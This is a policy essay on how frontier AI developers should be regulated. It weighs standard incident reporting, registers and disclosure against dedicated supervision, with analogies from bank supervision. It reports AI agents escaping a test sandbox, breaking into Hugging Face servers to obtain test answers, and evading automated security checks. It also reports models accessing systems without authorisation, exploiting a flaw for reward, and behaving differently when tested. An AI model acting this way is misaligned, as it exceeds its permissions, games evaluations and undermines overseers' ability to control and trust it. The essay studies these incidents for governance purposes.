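# Standard reporting and expert judgement in the regulation of frontier AI developers

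## What regulators of frontier AI developers do not know

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The most commonly named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their models are general-purpose, so one system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager made an early case for regulating these companies as a group. They argued that the next generation of models might be able to design chemical weapons, exploit flaws in critical software or evade human control. They could not say how likely this was, but thought it likely enough to justify regulating a handful of well-resourced companies.

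In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their closed test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

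A government that wants to oversee such companies has to decide whom to cover, what to ask them for and when to step in. On coverage, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should apply to large developers and not to particular models or uses. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly takes this approach. Its extra duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

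Deciding when to act is harder, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California's law eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that policymakers can use later. How much this helps depends on what kind of evidence is missing.

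### Three kinds of incomplete knowledge

Sometimes a developer knows something that the regulator does not, as in the well-documented Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents (models acting on their own over many steps) reaching the internet from their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could go on. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. The public learned of the May and June signals only on 26 August, from OpenAI's technical report. Some officials may have known more, since OpenAI told reporters that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. People inside the company had seen the missing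 facts up to three months before the report, and there was nothing scientifically difficult about them.

Gaps like this are widest in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before any public release. A regulator can learn about a released model without the company's help, from sources such as user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that no such sources exist for an internal model. It also describes a circular problem. To show that a system falls under the law, an official may need to know its size, capabilities and uses, but may have no power to demand those facts until the system falls under the law. The gap matters more if internal models are also the most worrying ones. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told reporters in November 2026 that they were, according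 to a summary in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

Some facts are unknown to developers as well as regulators. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that researchers keep finding unexpected abilities after training. Testing helps less than it used to, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release. Compulsory disclosure would not reveal such a capability, because even an honest company would not know to report it. More research and better tests might reveal it.

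In an intermediate case, the company holds the record but nobody has read it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives an idea of the work involved. A duty to report what the company already knew would not have brought these incidents to light, though a duty to check its transcripts might have.

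Knowledge also goes out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with further training, new tools and new uses. By March the system may be substantially different, but the company can describe each change as immaterial, and the January assessment is still the latest on file. Published facts go out of date too. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* named OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment. By late August, Axios could add Meta. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is now far out of date, and any threshold a regulator had based on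 it would be too.

### Rules, principles and two sorts of information

The usual remedies come with a vocabulary that lawyers and economists worked out long before AI.

A *rule* is a requirement whose content is fixed before the case arises. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit: a driver who exceeds it has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A *principle* is open-ended, like "drive with reasonable care" or "manage risk adequately", and whoever applies it has to decide what it means. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a principle gets its content afterwards. (Kaplow and Korobkin, like most lawyers, call a principle a "standard", a word that is too easy to confuse with standard forms and technical standards.) In practice, requirements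 fall on a spectrum between the two. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) puts "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" near the principle end, and a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol near the rule end.

*Standard reporting* means that every company covered sends in the same information, in the same form and at set times. It suits what economists call *hard information*, which *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) describes as quantitative, easy to store and the same in meaning whoever collected it. Test scores are hard information, and so are counts of security incidents if every company counts them the same way. *Soft information* depends on context and on who gathered it. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman) studies the kind that loan officers pick up by dealing repeatedly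 with the same borrower, which is private, qualitative and costly to verify. In an AI company, soft information might be an impression that the safety team raises objections and managers overrule them, which a standard form would record poorly.

*Specialist judgement* is an expert's conclusion about a particular case, reached without a fixed procedure. *Discretion* is an official's legal freedom to choose what to examine and how to respond. The two often go together, but either can exist without the other. An official may, for example, have wide discretion but little understanding of how models work. *Supervision* is meant to combine the two. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines it as strong powers to gather information, together with discretionary authority to act on that information.

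### Three separate choices

Debates about oversight often set "rules" against "experts", but each side combines answers to three separate questions. The first is whether information arrives in a fixed form or because somebody asks for it. The second is whether the decision follows a rule or a judgement. The third is whether the arrangement is formal, with the force of law, or informal and dependent on the company's consent.

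The answers can combine in almost any way. Bank supervisors' work is discretionary but formal, because statute gives them the power to decide what to ask for and to judge what they find. Rules can also be voluntary. Several frontier developers have published *safety frameworks*, documents in which a company says how it will assess and limit severe risks. xAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, which is a mechanical rule that the company chose for itself. Regulators who request information at their discretion can still apply a fixed rule afterwards. A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, and would flatly ban developers from releasing a system without complying.

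Keeping the questions separate matters because evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. If experts invited in by a company fail to mention a problem, they may have judged poorly, or their agreement may have let the company decide what they saw. Only poor judgement would count against appointing the same experts to a government post.

### An invented case: the unauthorised action

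Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks in a closed environment. On day 1 the model cannot reach a file it needs. Without authorisation, it uses a password found in an old log to open another team's storage area, copies the file and finishes the task with full marks. On day 4 an engineer notices, changes the password and leaves a two-line note in the team's chat channel. Testing continues. Nothing has left the company and no customer has noticed anything.

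Axios describes a case from OpenAI's technical report in which an agent had to rebuild a program. The agent used a security flaw to look inside the original, copied what it found, and earned a reward in training for finishing the task.

This case involves all three kinds of incomplete knowledge. The company has the engineer's note, but the regulator does not. Nobody knows whether the model would do the same to a stranger's computers. If last month's assessment found that the model stayed within its permissions, it is now out of date.

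**Under a reporting rule.** Suppose the law gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so that a report would be due by day 19. What the regulator learns then depends on how the law defines an incident. If the definition requires injury, large damage or proven deception that points to catastrophic risk, the company's lawyers will probably conclude that they owe no report, and the regulator learns nothing. Existing state laws are roughly of this type, and Arnold and Llerena think they arguably did not cover even the Hugging Face breach. If the definition instead covers any case in which a model uses a password that nobody gave it, the regulator has a date and a short summary by day 19. It does not learn how hard the password was to find, or that testing continued, unless the form has a line for these. But it gets the same few facts from every other company, so it can see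 whether such cases are becoming more common. It gets them without anyone on its staff having to think of asking, and a company that knew and stayed silent has plainly broken the law.

**Under supervision**, there is no fixed day by which the regulator learns about the password. A supervisor who meets the safety team every week might hear about it on day 5, find it in the logs on day 40, or never learn of it. Once she knows, she can seek much more information than the form requires. After the Hugging Face breach, outside analysts listed the kinds of questions a supervisor might ask. Arnold and Llerena would ask what prompts and incentives the model had, how secure the test environment was, and whether similar incidents had happened before. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* adds whether the company has a protocol for telling its leadership and the government, whether staff followed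 it, and whether the same model is in use elsewhere in the company. Depending on the answers, a supervisor with the powers that Wills describes could give informal advice, require changes or delay a launch. She could also accept the engineer's view that this was just a stray password, and close the file. A colleague assigned to a different developer might treat the same event as an emergency.

**Under an informal arrangement with outside experts**, the experts can see as much as a supervisor would. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside specialist with access close to that of an employee, might read the engineer's note on the day it appears. But the agreement limits what the experts can tell the regulator and when. OpenAI's arrangement after the Hugging Face breach was fairly open. OpenAI (2026) said that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour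 and publish the terms and scope of their work along with the findings. Their assessment came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the assessment found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. An incident form is unlikely to have covered that. However, OpenAI invited the groups after another company had announced a break-in. In the invented case there is no break-in, so the company has little reason to bring in experts if none are already there. Experts who are already inside and alarmed can argue, or leave if the terms permit it, but they cannot order the testing to stop.

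Which arrangement a government should prefer depends on factual questions that a thought experiment cannot settle. One is whether developers' reports stay accurate once decisions depend on them. A developer that dislikes its incident count can lower it without lying, by changing where it draws the line between an unauthorised action and a configuration error. Another is whether experts judge well. Two experts reading the same log might disagree about whether the borrowed password was a housekeeping failure or an early sign that the model treats security as an obstacle. It would help to know how often experts agree in such cases and how often they turn out to be right.

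The supervisor's supposed advantage, that discretion finds what procedures miss, depends on whether she would in fact have opened that chat channel, out of the thousands that a large company has. It is also uncertain whether supervisors would keep using their discretion honestly. Wills, who favours supervision, concedes that they may become too deferential to companies that can pay far higher salaries than the state. A regulator's drift towards serving the companies it oversees is called *capture*. It would be hard to spot here, because a supervisor who let the testing continue after thinking it through would leave the same entry in the file as one who did so because she hoped for a job at the company.

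## The case for fixed rules and standard reports

Supporters of fixed rules worry that the public cannot find out which supervisors are lazy or captured, though few think that most are. The case of the borrowed password illustrates this problem. By contrast, anyone can see whether a company has filed a report.

### What a fixed form makes possible

Suppose a developer reports that its models used passwords without permission 40 times last year. Officials can learn very little from that figure alone. But if four other developers answered the same question and reported between three and nine cases each, officials have a reason to contact the first company, even if its count is higher only because it checks more thoroughly.

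Regulators can compare companies' figures only if the companies are answering the same question. Under the rules of the 2000s, large banks used their own models to work out how large a financial cushion they needed, so two banks could give different answers for similar loans. In 2009 the UK's Financial Services Authority asked banks how large a cushion they would hold against the same hypothetical set of investments. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech from the Bank of England, proposed repeating the exercise internationally because more than half of investors did not understand or trust the banks' figures. An AI regulator could ask every developer to classify the same ten invented incidents, to find out how much their definitions differ before comparing their incident counts.

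If the regulator publishes the reports, other people can check them. An engineer who remembers an incident can notice that it is missing from her employer's return, but she cannot check what the safety team told a supervisor in private. Taylor (2011), in *Numbers, character and trust in early Victorian Britain*, describes a similar problem for investors, as companies grew too large for most of them to deal with the directors in person. Some trust shifted to balance sheets and financial reports, in tension with the older habit of trusting the gentlemen in charge. Taylor's case study is a fraudulent insurance company. Companies can falsify balance sheets too, but a sceptic can test a false figure once it is in print.

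Clear rules also help companies that want to comply. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer told to report any use of an unauthorised password within 15 days knows what to do and by when. If the law only requires her company to manage risk adequately, she has to guess how an official will judge the incident a year later. Vague duties can even put cautious companies at a disadvantage, because they read the duties broadly and spend money complying while a careless rival reads them narrowly and launches first.

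Fixed rules are also easier for courts to apply. A judge can tell from a date stamp whether a report met a 19-day deadline. She would need expert witnesses to decide whether a company managed its risks adequately, and many of the best-qualified people work for developers or used to. She may also hesitate to punish a company for breaching a duty if it could not have known beforehand what the duty required.

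Even a small agency can handle standard reports. A clerk with a spreadsheet can check that five forms have arrived and that no figure has changed sharply. A new regulator could do this in its first month, before it had hired anyone able to argue with a developer's safety team on equal terms.

Banking history suggests that this saving lasts only while the rules stay short. According to Haldane and Madouros, the Bank of England supervised banks informally with about 30 people until the late 1970s. The UK had fewer than 80 supervisors of financial firms in 1979, and the number rose almost forty-fold as the rulebook grew. The first British reporting forms, in 1974, could have around 150 entries. George Blunden, later the Bank's deputy governor, wrote on the original proposal that "we may miss the wood from the trees". By 2012 banks were filling in more than 7,500 entries.

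### What rules and principles cost

Kaplow (1992) weighs the effort of writing a law against the effort of using it. Rules usually take more work to create than principles, because lawmakers have to decide the answer in advance. Under a principle, each company, and then each court or official, has to work out the answer afresh, which makes principles harder to apply. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

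In an invented example, a rule costs 10 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a principle costs 2 to write and 3 each time. Over *N* cases, the rule costs 10 + *N* and the principle costs 2 + 3*N*. Both cost 14 at four cases, and the rule saves 2 for every case after that.

That calculation assumes that lawmakers write the rule only once. If AI changes so quickly that they have to rewrite it every year for ten years, each version costs the full 10. The principle needs no rewriting, because the meaning of "manage risk adequately" changes each year while the text stays the same. The table also includes a middle case, in which lawmakers write the rule once and then amend it nine times at a cost of 2.

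| Over ten years | Cost of the rule | Cost of the principle | The rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers never change the rule | 10 + *N* | 2 + 3*N* | 4 cases |
| They amend it each year | 28 + *N* | 2 + 3*N* | 13 cases |
| They rewrite it each year | 100 + *N* | 2 + 3*N* | 49 cases |

If lawmakers rewrite the rule every year, the break-even point rises from four cases to 49. Five frontier developers producing one case a year each would make 50 cases in ten years, at which point the rule and the principle cost almost the same (150 and 152). With four developers, the principle costs less (122, against 140 for the rule). Rewriting the rule every six months would raise the break-even point to 99 cases. The case for rules is therefore weaker in frontier AI, which has few developers and changes fast.

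But even a few developers can produce many cases. A company may decide only a few times a year whether a major new model is safe to release, while its models may do something reportable every week. If five developers each have 20 such incidents a year, there are 1,000 cases in ten years. Even a rule that lawmakers rewrite every year then costs 1,100, compared with 3,002 for the principle. On these numbers, the argument for rules is much stronger for incident reports than for release decisions.

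The arithmetic covers the cost of reaching decisions but not whether the decisions are right. A rule may catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct. Kaplow treats that as partly a separate issue, because how detailed a law is and when lawmakers settle its content are different questions. Lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a principle crudely.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the costs, but in practice a developer knows far better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost. A fixed rule leaves less room for dispute than a principle, under which the developer can claim that the safeguard is ruinously expensive and an official may be unable to check.

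A more serious problem is the assumption that lawmakers can find the right answer in advance if they spend enough on drafting. A larger budget would not tell them whether the model that borrowed the password would also break into a stranger's computer. This is less of a problem for reporting rules than for rules about safety measures, because it is easier to know what to ask a company than to know what the company should do about the answer.

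### Simple rules and failing banks

Haldane and Madouros offer a different reason to favour rules, which applies when nobody knows the odds. They argue that bank regulators should learn from how a dog catches a frisbee. The physics is hard, but the dog can do it by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. A formula that takes account of every detail does best when the probabilities are known. When they aren't, a formula with many parts, fitted to a short stretch of history, reflects accidents of that history as well as real patterns. A simpler formula leaves out the accidents along with the detail, and may predict better.

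Their main test concerns bank capital, the money that shareholders lose before anyone else does. The *leverage ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets, counting every asset equally. A *risk-weighted ratio* gives safer assets less weight. A bank with 4 of capital and 100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. If the bank's models give those assets a risk-weighted value of only 40, its risk-weighted ratio is 10 per cent. The rules for risk-weighting became steadily more elaborate. The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, ran to 30 pages, and the 2010 version ran to 616. For a large bank, the number of calculations rose from single figures to several million.

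Haldane and Madouros examined which ratios could have identified the banks that later failed, using a sample of about 100 of the world's largest banks, all with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later collapsed or needed government intervention. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the failed and surviving banks, but leverage ratios were significantly lower at the failed banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average. A still simpler measure, the bank's stock market value relative to its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much as the risk-weighted ratio.

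Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the result was reversed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros give two possible reasons. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Or small banks may be simple enough for a detailed formula to work.

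To choose between these explanations, they tried to predict failures among the small banks from five standard signs of health, including capital, earnings and liquidity (roughly, ready cash). When they fitted a formula combining all five signs to only 100 banks, it did worse than any one sign alone and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks the formula improved, but liquidity alone still did better. GlobalCapital's *When regulators admit they cannot know* reports similar work at the Bank of England, in which four simple tests, including the leverage ratio and the loan-to-deposit ratio, predicted failures better than the modelled capital rules.

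This is good evidence against complicated formulas, although the test of large banks covers a single crisis. Another weakness is that once regulators rely on the leverage ratio, banks have a reason to hold riskier assets for the same score. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this and therefore recommend that regulators give the two ratios more equal weight.

Frontier AI has a short history and unknown probabilities, so on their argument simple rules should suit it. But it lacks a good simple measure. A thin cushion of capital is very close to the direct cause of a bank's failure. The computing power used to train a model gives some indication of how capable it is likely to be, but only an indirect one of how likely it is to do harm. There is also no list of failed developers, as there is of failed banks, on which to test a better measure.

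Haldane and Madouros want more room for expert judgement, with fewer and much more experienced supervisors working from a smaller rulebook. They think the duty to monitor many small risks may have led supervisors before the crisis to overlook the ones that could cause a bank to fail. They compared simple formulas with complicated ones, but did not test either against the opinion of a good supervisor. Their results therefore support a short rule over a long one, but don't show whether a short rule does better than an expert.

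### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that professions adopt explicit, quantitative procedures when outsiders do not trust them, according to the summary in Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024). This explanation does not assume that fixed methods work better. Professionals whom the public trusts look at the figures and then use their own judgement, while those it distrusts have to show how they reached their decisions. Unelected officials are especially vulnerable to accusations of bias because they have no electoral mandate to point to.

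One of Porter's cases comes from Victorian insurance. Some companies collected premiums for years and then collapsed, leaving customers with worthless policies. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted to know how the government could tell a sound insurer from an unsound one. Reformers hoped for uniform accounts that anybody could compare. Experienced actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, replied that no set procedure would do because soundness depended on judgement. They said that if the state imposed uniform rules of calculation, it might get "uniform errors". A decade earlier, the actuary Charles Ansell had told another committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university who knew nothing about the business.

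Not all actuaries agreed. Thomas Rowe Edmonds, a reformer, wanted the data behind life expectancy tables made public and met resistance. But the defenders of judgement held off the pressure to spell out their criteria. American accountants faced similar demands in the twentieth century and were less successful in resisting them, although one, Walter Wilcox, protested in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy".

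The actuaries had a point about uniform errors. If a law requires every AI developer to use the same test for dangerous capabilities, they will all miss whatever that test misses. Developers who use different tests will also make mistakes, but perhaps not the same ones. But the actuaries who gave this evidence came from reputable companies and had an interest in keeping the government out of their offices. A customer choosing a policy could not easily tell their judgement from that of an actuary at a company about to collapse. The public faces much the same difficulty today when AI developers say that only insiders can assess their models.

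Porter's history doesn't fully support either approach. He doubts that society gains by replacing judgement with procedure, and some of his cases support him. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, had to show that a project's benefits exceeded its costs. Officials then fought over what counted as a benefit, and the figures changed with the politics, but the dispute was at least about something others could see. *In Numbers We Trust*, another review of the book, published in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that people now argue openly about the values and assumptions behind environmental risk assessments, and that the field is stronger for admitting its weaknesses.

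This is probably the best reason for a new AI agency to begin with standard reports. The agency has no record of good decisions to counter suspicion that it is soft on the industry or hostile to it. Starting with standard reports also doesn't commit it to fixed procedures for everything. Surfing Complexity notes that in medicine, regulators imposed objective measures for evaluating drugs, while doctors continued to use their own judgement in diagnosis.

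### Registration and disclosure in AI

All these arguments depend on the government knowing which models exist. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that it often does not, and that fixing this should come before any safety rule. Modern states depend on basic knowledge of who and what is out there, which she calls *legibility*, a term from the political scientist James Scott. States mapped land and imposed surnames partly to collect taxes. They now register companies, cars, pesticides and share offerings. When Hadfield surveyed the law in mid-2025, the United States had no register of AI models, while China had registration schemes for algorithms and chatbots.

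She argues that AI needs a register more than most industries do because outsiders have so few other ways to learn about it. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and can predict a good deal about the car from public science. But academic researchers cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model, they have no established theory for predicting what it will do, and trade secrecy covers much of how the company made it.

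Hadfield first proposed a register in July 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would have to tell the government the model's size, how much computing power and data were used to train it, and where the data came from. It would also have to disclose which tests it had run and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. No particular test or score would be required, but the developer could face penalties for fraud or omissions. The first threshold would be just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. The three chose that point because the government's knowledge ended there, and they did not claim that danger began there.

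Business customers would do much of the enforcement. A company buying access to a model would have to check that the model was on the register or face penalties, just as an employer has to check that a new recruit may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would therefore have to register in order to sell. Officials could also suspend registrations if one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, and customers would then have to stop using the models.

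The scheme is clever for models on sale but much weaker for models that developers use only in-house, because those have no customers to check the register. A register of models for deployment might well have left out the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Lawmakers could require developers to register internal models too, but they would have to enforce the rule without customers' help.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, make a related case for public disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It responds to the evidence dilemma by proposing laws that produce evidence for later lawmakers. It also draws on the history of the internet to warn that early choices are hard to undo.

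Developers had not adopted common disclosure practices on their own. Bommasani and colleagues found the industry opaque about where it got its data, how it kept models safe and secure, how it tested them before release and what happened afterwards. They want policymakers to set clear requirements for what companies publish. Because they do not expect companies' statements to be enough, they also want protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They propose a system for reporting harms that appear once a model is in use, since even a perfectly designed safety policy would not prevent every harm. Existing agencies might be able to act on some of those reports without new powers over AI.

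Cuéllar helped write Hadfield's proposal and was one of the three leaders of the California report, which helps explain why the two proposals agree. They differ on who sees the information. Hadfield's register is confidential to the government, which makes it easier to ask for commercially sensitive facts but prevents journalists, researchers and rival companies from scrutinising the information. The California report recommends making much of it public. Hadfield sees no conflict between the two approaches and would let lawmakers adopt public disclosure alongside the register. A developer might then give officials the details of a security flaw and publish the number of incidents.

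### Keeping rules up to date

The usual objection to setting requirements in advance is that AI changes faster than legislatures do, so thresholds soon go out of date. Worse, a company that has met an obsolete requirement can cite its compliance as proof that it was careful. Hadfield accepts much of this objection. She thinks that AI changes so fast and is so opaque that it is almost impossible to specify in detail what developers should do, and that this helps explain why governments have enacted so little.

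One reply is to limit how old a rule can get, either by putting a review date in the law or by letting the rule lapse unless the legislature renews it. Bommasani and colleagues add that a review should be able to replace the measure itself as well as change the number. If smaller models become dangerous, for example, raising a threshold for computing power makes matters worse. But scheduled reviews don't help with surprises that come between them, and if a rule lapses automatically, companies that dislike it can end it just by delaying the vote.

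Legislators can instead set the purpose of the reports in statute and let an agency decide each year what counts as an incident or which models the law covers. In the worked example, amending the rule costs 2, while rewriting it costs 10, so delegation lowers the break-even point from 49 cases to 13. The objection is that this reintroduces discretion, because an agency that can redefine "incident" has a good deal of power over the companies it oversees. But the agency has to use that power in advance and for every company at once, so an official who wants to favour one developer has to give its competitors the same benefit. The agency will also need people who understand the technology well enough to know when a definition has stopped working, and clerical staff may not.

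Other rules go out of date slowly because they don't depend on how models currently work. A law can require a company to test a model before each new use, keep the results for five years, name the person who approved the launch and report incidents within 15 days. Hadfield's register is another example, because it records which tests a developer ran without prescribing any. Short prohibitions can also last. Haldane and Madouros point to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 37-page American banking law of 1933, which outlasted the far longer capital agreement of 2004 by some 60 years, and they think its simplicity was one reason.

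Supporters of rules about process sometimes overlook that if the law requires only that a company write a plan for managing risk and follow it, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield calls this a democratic deficit, and thinks it matters far more for AI than for food safety, where the dangers are well understood. A developer could write a weak plan, follow it exactly and file every report on time. The regulator could object only if it had somebody who could explain what was wrong with the plan.

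## The case for supervision by specialists

Suppose the plan says that staff will review "significant" security events within a month, and the company does so. A supervisor could still ask how many events the staff had judged insignificant, pick five and read the logs. If one of them involved the borrowed password, she could tell the company that its definition was too narrow, then return six weeks later to check whether anyone had changed it.

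The first argument for giving officials this power is that little can yet be written into rules. Wills points out that many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative. Supervision helps with the evidence dilemma because officials can begin by watching and giving advice. If they find evidence of serious risk or wrongdoing, they can do more without waiting for a new statute, and by then the state will have some people who understand the industry. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested a supervisory authority for frontier AI in 2023.

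In its most intensive form, supervision is *dedicated* and *continuous*. Each company has its own team of officials, who work on it all year instead of arriving for an annual inspection. The officials may have desks at the company, like inspectors based inside a nuclear power station, but this matters less than having the same few people keep studying the same company.

### How bank supervisors work

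Much of what supervisors do is confidential, so outsiders rarely see it described. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) gave an unusually detailed account of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that oversees most of the country's biggest financial companies. They worked there and drew on conversations with supervisors, internal guidance and staff time records. They did not assess whether the supervision was effective.

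In 2014 the New York Fed's supervisory teams for the largest companies had between 8 and 21 people each, with an average of 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as a bank running short of cash, added about nine more per company. Altogether, about 240 full-time-equivalent staff covered roughly a dozen companies. The head of each team dealt with the chief executive and the board. Other members followed the company's finances, main lines of business or governance.

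Small banks still had a traditional examination once a year, which assessed their condition on a single date. The largest banks sent in reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Some reports were standard forms, and others were documents that managers had produced for their own use. Supervisors were particularly interested in papers written for the board, because these showed what the people making decisions had known. Supervisors could also ask for any other report the company produced.

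The teams met managers regularly, sometimes without an agenda. Eisenbach and colleagues give "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as an example of the questions the teams asked. Team members often put the same question to several people, since inconsistent answers could be a sign of trouble. On a reporting form, the company would give one answer that it had agreed on beforehand.

If something looked wrong, the team could arrange extra meetings, request special data and test individual transactions. It could also open a formal examination, with an introductory letter, a memo setting out the questions, a closing meeting and a written report. Teams often preferred the informal steps because they were quicker. About half their work involved comparing companies. In 2016, for example, the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of 33 companies side by side, and it could restrict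 dividends at any company whose plan it rejected.

Most of the criticism that followed was private. The table shows what supervisors issued to the largest companies in the New York district between January 2011 and November 2014, with figures rounded to the nearest ten.

| Type of action | Number | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | No |
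| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | 20 | No |
| Formal action, such as a fine or a cease-and-desist order | 20 | Yes |

A company that received one of the milder notices normally wrote a plan to fix the problem, and the team checked that the company had carried it out. If it had not, supervisors could escalate, and if the problem was bad enough they could go straight to a severe measure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that these graduated measures are much of the reason bank supervision works. A bank takes a private warning seriously because it knows that an order may follow and it cannot get rid of the supervisor by ceasing to pay her.

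### Why access needs discretion

An official with a legal right to see everything inside a company would still have to decide what to read first. The New York Fed's teams of around 20 people per company received more material than they could study closely, so they looked mainly for changes since the last report. A statute could remove this choice by listing the documents officials must read, but that would be a longer version of standard reporting. Access beyond a fixed list is useful only if someone is free to choose what to examine.

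The case for also giving officials freedom in how they respond is less obvious, because a law could let them look wherever they liked and still fix the penalty for whatever they found. Wills argues that companies cooperate more when openness can earn them lighter treatment. If every unauthorised password led to an automatic fine, engineers would soon learn not to mention passwords in meetings with the supervisor.

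Repeated dealings give a company even more reason to be open. In an invented example, telling the supervisor about the password costs the company 1, in staff time spent answering questions. Hiding it costs nothing unless she finds out, in which case she orders an investigation that costs the company 30. If an inspector visits once and has a 2 per cent chance of finding the incident, the expected cost of hiding it is 0.6, so the company does better to hide it. A team with the same chance every month for two years has a 38 per cent chance of finding it. That raises the expected cost of hiding it to about 11.5, so the company does much better to tell her.

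The supervisor also risks losing the staff's candour. If she demands pointless documents or treats every admission as a crime, they will tell her only what the law requires. Fear of this may tempt her to go easy on the company, which is one way that regulatory capture begins.

These relationships can be shorter than "dedicated" suggests. The Federal Reserve moves the heads of its teams to another company at least every five years, partly so that they don't come to see things as the bank does. In records from 2000 onwards, team heads at the largest companies had typically stayed for only about 2.3 years. That is long enough for the calculation above to hold, but it gives them little time to learn how a giant bank operates.

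### From banks to AI developers

The argument for giving frontier AI developers the same treatment has five premises:

1. Companies adapt to requirements they can predict, and learn to satisfy the wording without serving the purpose.
2. Some companies are so complicated that officials can understand them only by studying them full-time.
3. Danger can grow between scheduled checks.
4. The possible harm is great enough to justify an expensive form of regulation.
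5. There are few enough companies for a government to supervise each one closely.

When requirements are predictable, a developer can prepare its models for the tests it knows will count. It is harder to prepare for an official who might ask about anything. Each year the New York Fed's teams write a plan of what they will examine, and they do not show it to the company they supervise. An AI supervisor could similarly decide, without telling the developer, to spend March examining how staff handle alerts at weekends.

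The money at stake gives AI developers a motive to game their requirements. Banks have a long record of doing so, but it isn't clear which features of an industry make the problem severe, or how fully AI shares them. If a supervisor keeps her questions unpredictable by asking each developer something different, she can no longer compare their answers. The New York Fed's even split between studying single companies and comparing them seems a sensible response to this problem.

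A frontier developer is probably a simpler organisation than a global bank, which may have thousands of subsidiaries, but its product is harder for outsiders to understand. Bankers can estimate how much they might lose on a very bad day, and nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a reactor core is to be damaged. These estimates can be badly wrong, but people in those industries know what they are meant to measure. No comparable measure exists for the safety of an AI model.

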